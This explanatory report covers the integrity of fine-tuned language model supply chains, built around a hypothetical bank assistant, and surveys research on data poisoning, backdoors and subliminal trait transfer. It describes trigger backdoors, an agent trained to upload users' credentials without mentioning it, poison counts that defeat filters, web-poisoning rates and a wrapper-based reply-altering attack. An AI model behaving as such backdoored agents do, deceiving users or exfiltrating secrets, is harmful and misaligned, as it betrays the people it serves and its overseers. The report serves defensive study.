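# Integrity of the training data, pipelines and model registries behind fine-tuned language models

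## How a custom-trained language model service is built and what integrity means for it

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time, using billions of stored numbers called weights. Almost no company can afford to train one from scratch, so a company that wants a model for its own work usually starts with a general-purpose base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of that work. Any model made from a base model, whether by further training, merging or compression, is a tuned derivative of it.

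The deployer, the organisation that puts the result in front of users, rarely makes all the parts. The base model may come from a laboratory abroad, the training examples from a contractor, the machines from a cloud company and much of the software from developers it doesn't know. For the software alone, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects that together can take an AI system from data collection to live service. They found that these projects draw in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, about four-fifths of which arrive only as dependencies of other packages. Somebody could tamper with any of these parts, and some of them change without an attacker. The deployer has to work out what it can know about a tuned model when the base model and the tuning come from different suppliers.

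Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about cards, fees and disputed payments. This example is hypothetical, but its parts and tools are ordinary.

### From base model to adapter

The bank begins by downloading an open base model with 8 billion weights, which the publisher lets anyone copy. The model comes from a model registry, a service that stores and distributes models by name and version. Hugging Face runs the largest public one. The publisher chose the training data, trillions of words that the bank has no practical way to review. Anyone who controls the publisher's account can replace the files on the registry, and so can the registry's operator. Neither can change the copy the bank has already downloaded, but the bank's own administrators can.

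The tuning dataset comes next. It might hold 20,000 past support conversations, each pairing a customer's question with an answer the bank would be happy to give. The bank owns this file but wrote only part of it. Customers typed the questions, a labelling contractor tidied the answers, and scripts filtered and reformatted both. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a source system can change its fields or cleaning rules, and the change will pass into the dataset unnoticed, without a new version number. Logs and user ratings from a live service also often return as training data, so any customer who uses the chat could slightly influence the assistant's next version. Placing examples in the dataset to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants is called data poisoning.

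The training job runs on rented machines. A program feeds the model a question, adjusts the weights to make the approved answer slightly more likely, and repeats this thousands of times. The bank's engineers control the settings and the cloud company controls the hardware. Anyone who has the job's credentials, or who can slip code into a package it loads, can swap the data, the base model or the finished weights. So can any firm the bank hires to do the tuning. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack by such a contractor, who delivers a model that writes much the same text as before but builds it from more and smaller fragments. Every answer then takes more computation, though a customer reading the answers would notice little wrong.

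A model of this kind keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and multiplies them with the numbers that represent the text. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry and leaves the bank with a second model as big as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it:

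$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The tuner picks a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. $B$ starts as all zeros, so before the first training step $W'$ equals $W$ and the model behaves exactly like its base. Training then changes only $A$ and $B$.

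$A$ and $B$ hold far fewer numbers than the matrix they correct. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 128 times fewer. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that the $A$s and $B$s for every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, hold about 3 million numbers in total at rank 1. Rank 16 would then need under 50 million, roughly 0.6% of the base. At two bytes per number, the base fills about 16 gigabytes, and the adapter, the small file that holds all the $A$s and $B$s, fills about 100 megabytes. Hu and colleagues reduced the relative size further with GPT-3, adapting the 350-gigabyte model with 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and correcting only two kinds of matrix.

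Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. An adapter of only 100 megabytes can therefore probably hold whatever the bank, or an attacker, could teach the model by retraining all of it.

An adapter is usually stored as two files, one holding its weights and the other a short configuration. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the weights file for a base model of 350 million weights is 6.3 megabytes. Neither file contains the base. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that the loading software finds the base's name in the configuration file, loads the model of that name and applies the adapter to it. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that an adapter needs the exact base it was trained against, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined, yet no standard tool enforces the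 match. Hugging Face's software also lets a tuner retrain whole layers and save them in the adapter, so the bank shouldn't assume that every change in the file is a low-rank one.

### From registry to live endpoint

The bank stores the adapter in its internal registry as version 3 of its support assistant. Anyone with write access to that registry can then change what version 3 contains. Which files other systems get also depends on how they request the model. Bandit, a tool that looks for security faults in Python code, has a rule (*B615*) that flags any download from Hugging Face without a fixed revision, because an attacker could put new files behind an existing branch or tag name. The remedy is pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its commit (the identifier of one saved state of the files) or by a digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes).

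The model is finally deployed to an endpoint, the address to which the bank's app sends each customer's message. Before then, the engineers will probably change the files again. They may merge the adapter by computing $W'$ once, storing it in place of $W$ and dropping $A$ and $B$. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the merged model works as "a standalone model" and avoids the delay of running the adapter separately. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers the base, but this is possible only if someone has kept $BA$.

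The engineers may also quantize the model, storing each weight at lower precision. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces its possible values from 65,536 to 16 and shrinks the 16-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, particularly on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that people still call the quantized copy by the original's name, although it is a different set of numbers with different behaviour. The copy often comes from yet another party. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that publishers tend to release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the quantized files that people actually run.

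Two smaller parts, the tokenizer and the chat template, complete the service. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The wrong tokenizer would give the model numbers that stand for the wrong words. The chat template is a small program that combines the bank's standing instructions and the customer's messages into the text the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that different teams tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One needs each user message between an opening and a closing instruction marker, while the other needs a label with the speaker's role before each message. Either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template runs on every request and can contain conditions and loops, so a person who can edit it can change what the assistant does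 without changing the model's weights.

Whoever runs the serving system controls the endpoint and can change what it serves without editing any model file. A traffic rule can send customers to a different version. Hugging Face's software can also replace one LoRA adapter with another inside a running model, which is convenient for a company with many adapters, but the bank needs to log these replacements too.

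### Three arrangements

How much the bank can check depends on which files it ends up holding.

| Arrangement | What the bank holds | What it can compare with a recorded digest | Who can change the live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter kept apart from an open base | Base and adapter, as separate files | The base against the publisher's release, and the adapter against the training job's output | Whoever controls the bank's registry or servers |
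| Merged model | One set of weights | The merged file against its state just after the merge | Whoever controls the bank's registry or servers |
| Tuned model on a provider's servers | A model name | Only its own dataset, before the upload | The provider |

Keeping the adapter separate lets the bank check the most, because the publisher's 16 gigabytes stay exactly as published and everything new sits in one small file. Merging adds the adapter's changes to the base weights, so the publisher's digest no longer matches. The bank can still partly check a merged model by subtracting the public base weights $W$ from the merged weights $W'$. After an honest LoRA run, the difference should have rank no higher than $r$, apart from rounding and any layers the tuner retrained whole. If the rank is higher for any other reason, the contractor did something other than the contracted work. Quantization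 is also a fixed calculation, so a bank that kept the inputs can repeat it with the same software and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking every repeatable step this way, so that training is the only step the bank has to accept on other evidence.

With a hosted model, none of this is available to the bank. It uploads its dataset to a provider's fine-tuning service and gets back a model name to use in its requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this interface as one of four kinds of access an attacker may have. An attacker with this access can only upload data and observe the output, and the paying customer sees no more than that.

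### Intact bytes and intended behaviour

"Integrity" covers two properties here, and a service can have either without the other. Byte integrity means that the files in use are, bit for bit, the ones the bank intended. Behavioural integrity means that the model acts as the bank intended, on unusual requests as well as common ones.

Hashing is a very good test of whether a file's bytes have changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. NIST, the US standards institute, requires approved hash functions to make it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. According to its glossary, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. If the bank records the adapter's digest when training ends and computes it again when the endpoint loads the file, a match means the bytes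 are the same. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a store that names each file by its digest, so a changed file can't keep its old name.

Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, says digests are used to detect whether a file has changed "since the digests were generated", so they can't reveal earlier alterations. The digest must also be stored where an attacker can't write, or he could replace it along with the file. Signatures and provenance records help with this by tying a file to a known maker and an account of how it was made.

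A digest does not show how a model behaves. The hash function treats the adapter as a string of bits, so a harmful adapter gets as valid a digest as a harmless one. If somebody poisons the support conversations in March and the bank trains in April, every digest comparison from April onwards will succeed. Cesarano and Monperrus write that a hash "authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it". With ordinary software, the bank could sometimes rebuild the program from its source and check whether the digests match. This check doesn't work for training, because the order in which parallel processors finish their sums affects the rounding, and the differences compound over many steps. Two untampered runs on the same data end with different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

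That leaves examining or testing the model itself. This is hard when the model contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, usually a trigger such as a particular phrase. *Model-as-a-Trojan*, a paper from October 2026, argues that safe file formats and malware scanners catch only code that runs when a file loads, and that "nothing can" find a conditional behaviour in the weights before its condition arises.

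That is too strong if taken literally, because Li and colleagues review several methods that scan trained models for backdoors. But they also found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another, so the bank can't get as clear a yes or no from any scan as it gets from checking a digest.

The bank's tests can easily miss a planted behaviour that is rare. If the behaviour appears on one request in 100,000, a test of 2,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 2% chance of producing it even once. Ordinary tests are better at detecting a broad change, such as a model becoming more likely to answer harmful requests in general. Li and colleagues distinguish these shifts from backdoors because they need no trigger. They may also occur without an attacker, and a change in behaviour that nobody intended or announced is called drift.

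### Who the attackers are

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access, and four types matter to the bank. A data contributor can add or edit training examples and needs no other access. According to Li and colleagues, most research on attacks assumes this type of attacker. A model publisher offers a base model, an adapter or a finished derivative that is harmful from the start. The contractor in *FragToken* is in the same position, since the bank receives exactly the file he meant to send, so its digest will match.

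Digests are most useful against an intruder who breaks into the storage, the training machines or the registry from outside, provided the bank recorded them before the break-in. An insider, such as an employee with write access to the bank's registry, can file an altered adapter together with its new digest, and the endpoint will accept both. Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend separating duties and requiring a second person to approve changes.

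## Poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset

Of these attackers, the data contributor can reach only the tuning dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of the backdoors it tested depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Researchers had previously measured the attacker's power as a share of the data, for instance by assuming that he controlled 0.1% of it. That measure implied that larger datasets were safer, because he would have to write more examples to keep up his share.

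### Counting documents in pretraining

The study began with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a base model learns from raw text. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. They trained each of the eight pairings of model and dataset at all three doses of poison, with three random seeds per dose, for a total of 72 models.

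Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text.

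The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though the poison was over 20 times more dilute than in the smallest. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its charts of the same runs show the 7B and 13B models starting to break down after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, between 100 and 125.

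### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The second half of the study is closer to the bank's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, to answer them whenever a specific three-word trigger followed. Their datasets contained ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. They kept the last two groups equal in number, varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and trained five models at each setting.

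They then fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The term $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows. Any $n$ raised to a power close to zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset soon drops out. Putting numbers into the formula gives these rates:

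| Poisoned examples | ASR with 1,000 examples in all | ASR with 100,000 examples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

An attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples to reach 50% in the small dataset and about 20 in one a hundred times larger. For a file of 20,000 examples, like the bank's, the formula gives 19, or just under 0.1% of the file. The formula fits closely, with an average error of 0.7 percentage points, but the researchers warn that others would fit about as well, so it is safest to treat this one as a summary of the range they tested.

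They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, with only a paying customer's access. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and they couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. A second backdoor made the same model answer in German after the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Cutting its multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similarly low threshold for poisoned adapters, where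 a reliable backdoor in a 7B model takes 15 poisoned examples or fewer.

### Tests without the trigger

Two further measures show how hard such a backdoor is to detect. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, which here means refusing a harmful request. Near-trigger accuracy is how often it does so when the prompt contains a phrase that resembles the trigger. If both are high, even a tester who guesses almost the right words will see nothing odd. One Llama model, tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those with a similar phrase and all of those with neither.

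A company choosing between this model and a version tuned without poison would have picked the poisoned one if it had relied on ARC Easy, a standard benchmark of school science questions. The original Llama scored 95%, the version tuned without poison scored 50%, and the poisoned version scored 75%. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned version outscored the other tuned version because its training data was more varied.

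### Why the count might matter

Some experiments on Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion weights, resumed pretraining from a halfway point and varied how densely poisoned examples were packed into each training batch. Across most mixtures, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the attack succeeded, but when they filled a large part of each batch, the attack needed more of them. The reason may be that each batch produces only one gradient step, a single adjustment of the weights, so packing the same number of poisoned examples more densely means that fewer steps include them.

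Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Ten poisoned examples affect ten weight updates if they are spread over ten batches, but only one if they are all in the same batch. If the hypothesis is right, extra clean data mostly adds steps between the poisoned ones, and these clean steps weaken the backdoor only slowly.

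The hypothesis doesn't explain all of the researchers' results. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to poison Llama when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, although the number of poisoned steps should have been about the same. Fine-tuning on clean data first seems to have made the model harder to poison, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

### Harder behaviours, and clean data that helps the attacker

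Producing gibberish and switching to German are easy behaviors to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result doesn't by itself prove that so few documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. Anthropic had also called this an open question.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harder behaviour through fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. When the date in its instructions was 2026, the agent was meant to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning it in its reply. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No run learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made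 up 49% of the data, and success became common at around 1,000.

The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, but the threshold was roughly ten times higher than for the German backdoor. The different model and settings may explain some of that gap. Chance also mattered a lot near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture finished with almost identical training loss, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

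The clean examples limited how often the backdoor activated without its trigger. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor activated it on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, so adding too much poison makes an attack easier to detect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can help the attacker even more. In one experiment they trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. After training on these examples alone, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names, the share rose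 to 72% for Qwen3-8B, but it stayed low for other users.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always contain both the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (Michael), so nothing in them shows which of the two goes with the old-fashioned style. Training then attaches the style to the task, the stronger signal. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger. A simple regression model gives the share $L$ of the trait that appears when the trigger does:

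$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for the model to associate the poisoned behavior with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

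This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama results, because those datasets always paired the poisoned questions with an equal number of harmful questions and refusals, so they already contained the contrast. But it does mean the bank can't rely on checking a suspect contractor's batch by training a trial model on that batch alone. Even if the trial model shows nothing wrong, the batch could still plant a backdoor once the bank mixes it with its own good conversations.

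### How poison gets into the file

The most direct way to poison a fine-tuning dataset is through a contractor. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicalities of this less than those of poisoning web data. A labeller who cleans up a few hundred of the bank's answers could poison 50 of them.

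Customers have less control over the training examples, because they write the questions and the bank approves the answers. They could have more influence through their ratings if the bank trains on them, but here the percentage that is poisoned does seem to matter. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on training from human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. If the bank had 20,000 ratings, 5% would be 1,000 dishonest ones.

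Engineers may also add poisoned examples themselves by downloading a public dataset that improves their model's scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built datasets that both raise a model's benchmark result and plant a backdoor. The datasets did both in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, with attack success of 82% to 100% when 2% to 10% of the examples were poisoned. The trigger could be a subject instead of a strange phrase; one model learned to label any text about AI as negative. In some scenarios, the poison was in a benchmark's test questions, which the developer used to generate new training examples with a language model. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time, even though the developer discarded examples that were too similar to the originals.

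*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) argued that outsiders could already poison training data scraped from the web. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so an attacker can buy a listed address and put up new content. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, the paper estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining dataset.

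In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. In a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted in a simulation, and the usual language and quality filters then let 5.5% of those pages through. At these combined rates, 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset would therefore take around 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers ruled out online advertisements because their text never appears in the scraped page.

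A company that scrapes a few support forums for tuning data probably filters less than this, and each page makes up a larger share of its dataset. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is access to the data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### Filtering the file

Reading a random sample of the data can be effective protection. If 50 of the bank's 20,000 conversations are poisoned and someone reads 2,000 at random, they should find about five poisoned ones and have only a 0.5% chance of finding none. This works if a poisoned conversation looks wrong, as when a harmful answer follows three odd words. It works badly against Wu and colleagues' triggers, which are ordinary topics.

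Automatic filters that look for unusual text can miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean and 100 poisoned examples of mathematics training data, with each set to flag the most suspicious 2%. Most configurations flagged no poisoned examples, while picking 2% at random would have found about two. The poisoned examples were well-written and on topic, so they didn't look unusual.

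Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, ignore how an example reads and look at what it would do to the model. For each one they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights of the model's last layer. This is a matrix, and they split it into its main independent directions, each with a strength. They turn the 16 largest strengths into shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$ that add up to 1, and score the example by

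$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 if an example's gradient lies entirely in one direction and 1 if it is equally strong in all 16. A poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger, and in tests its gradient spread over more directions than a clean example's. The filter places its cut-off in the gap between the low scores and the high ones. On Llama-2-7B, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of attack, it caught every poisoned example, and the models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of zero. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, the bank's whole file would take 7 to 17 minutes.

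These are the best filtering results here, but they come from easier conditions than the bank might face. The lowest share of poison in the tests was 1%, about eleven times the 0.09% that was enough in the largest GPT-3.5-Turbo dataset. All the attacks planted the same kind of output, a malicious link. On one of the four datasets, the published scores also imply that a little under half of the examples the filter removed were clean.

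### Training after the poison

If poison gets through, later training may weaken it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success down to nearly zero. Continued clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, though slowly and at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also took GPT-3.5-Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a bank can't write such examples without knowing what was planted.

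Earlier results, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), were less encouraging. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic later training.

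In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later clean training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each into a command-issuing agent through three clean stages: training on worked examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script when a file path contained a certain company's name. The researchers counted a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts at a prompt. On this generous measure, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%, so the backdoor survived better in larger models.

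That took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Neither study shows a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents and is still strong after full clean training. Larger models also don't always retain more of the poison's effect. Graf and colleagues used poison to make models favour one company over a rival. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The results may differ because a mild preference and a fixed command fade differently.

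With an agent, the deployer can also check each command before it runs, without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that caught every malicious command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds.

### An attack that leaves the data alone

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that alters a model's replies without changing its training data or weights, so filtering the data or retraining the model would not help. The attack uses the wrapper, the code that prepares the customer's message for the model and formats the reply, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking marker, and the configuration file contains two digests. When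 the service runs, the wrapper computes one digest from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text. If both match the digests in the configuration file, the wrapper alters the model's finished reply. Someone who inspects either file alone will probably see nothing suspicious. The method worked in fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models, which is unsurprising because the model plays no part in the attack.

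The secret key has to be present where the service runs, so a stranger who only publishes files would still need a way to supply it. This attack is mainly relevant when the bank investigates a complaint. A wrapper that alters replies only under a hidden condition looks to a customer like a backdoor in the model, and the bank could spend weeks searching 20,000 conversations for poisoned examples that aren't there. If the bank logs the model's raw output as well as the text it sends, it can compare the two and see at once whether the wrapper made the change.

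## Training data that passes review and still changes the model

A patient reader could find most of the poisoned examples described so far, because each one contains the behaviour it teaches, such as a harmful answer or a reply in German. Other experiments have changed a model with examples that contain neither a trigger nor the behaviour that appears after training. These examples were lists of numbers, code with security holes, or ordinary helpful answers.

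### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model (the teacher) to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They used a filter to remove any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining lists. The student, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal in about 12% of its answers before training and about 60% afterwards.

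To rule out a general effect of training on numbers, the researchers trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no owl instruction. They also made a teacher broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully across many subjects. This teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

A human reviewer would have seen rows of three-digit numbers. Statistics don't help much either. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher model that loves pandas from those written by a neutral model. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

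### Why a shared base matters

The trait mostly failed to pass between different models. When Cloud and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. They explain this with a theorem about two models that start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the theorem briefly.

Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta\theta_T$ from the shared starting point. If the move is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts change by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student at the starting point that takes one training step to imitate those outputs, with step size $\eta$, moves by

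$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

Multiplying the two moves together shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta\theta_T^{\top}\,\delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's move, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's move was one small training step towards preferring owls, the student's step will also strengthen that preference or leave it unchanged. The proof requires the teacher and student to have the same $J$. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that two models with identical starting weights have the same $J$ at those weights. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

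Zhang and Chen stress that this guarantees only the first step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the later steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, yet it read 55% of digits correctly, against 10% by chance. Its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy dropped to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

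In language models, the signal seems fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts roughly like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. It also found that the student learns a closely aligned vector, and that undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half the effect. Different models represent the same concept by different vectors, which would explain why a model learns so little from numbers generated by a different one.

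### Where the effect fails to appear

Replications have been mixed. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B and found a much larger effect for politicians. Donald Trump's name appeared in 0.06% of a Qwen student's answers after training on neutral numbers, and in 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait, and the researchers don't know why.

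In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

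Hidden traits therefore look fragile, but this gives the bank little protection because it trains adapters and probably uses the same standing instructions in training and in service. At rank 16, the size assumed for the bank's adapter, the wolf rate was still 22%. It is also unclear whether full fine-tuning is always safe, because the strongest original results came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not disclosed the training method it uses.

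### Data written by a sibling model

Few companies fine-tune on random numbers, but many fine-tune on text that a model has written or reworded. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. A student model trained on these paraphrases named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gap was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. A reviewer would have seen accurate paraphrases. However, only two of the five animals tested showed a strong effect, and the teacher and student were always the same model.

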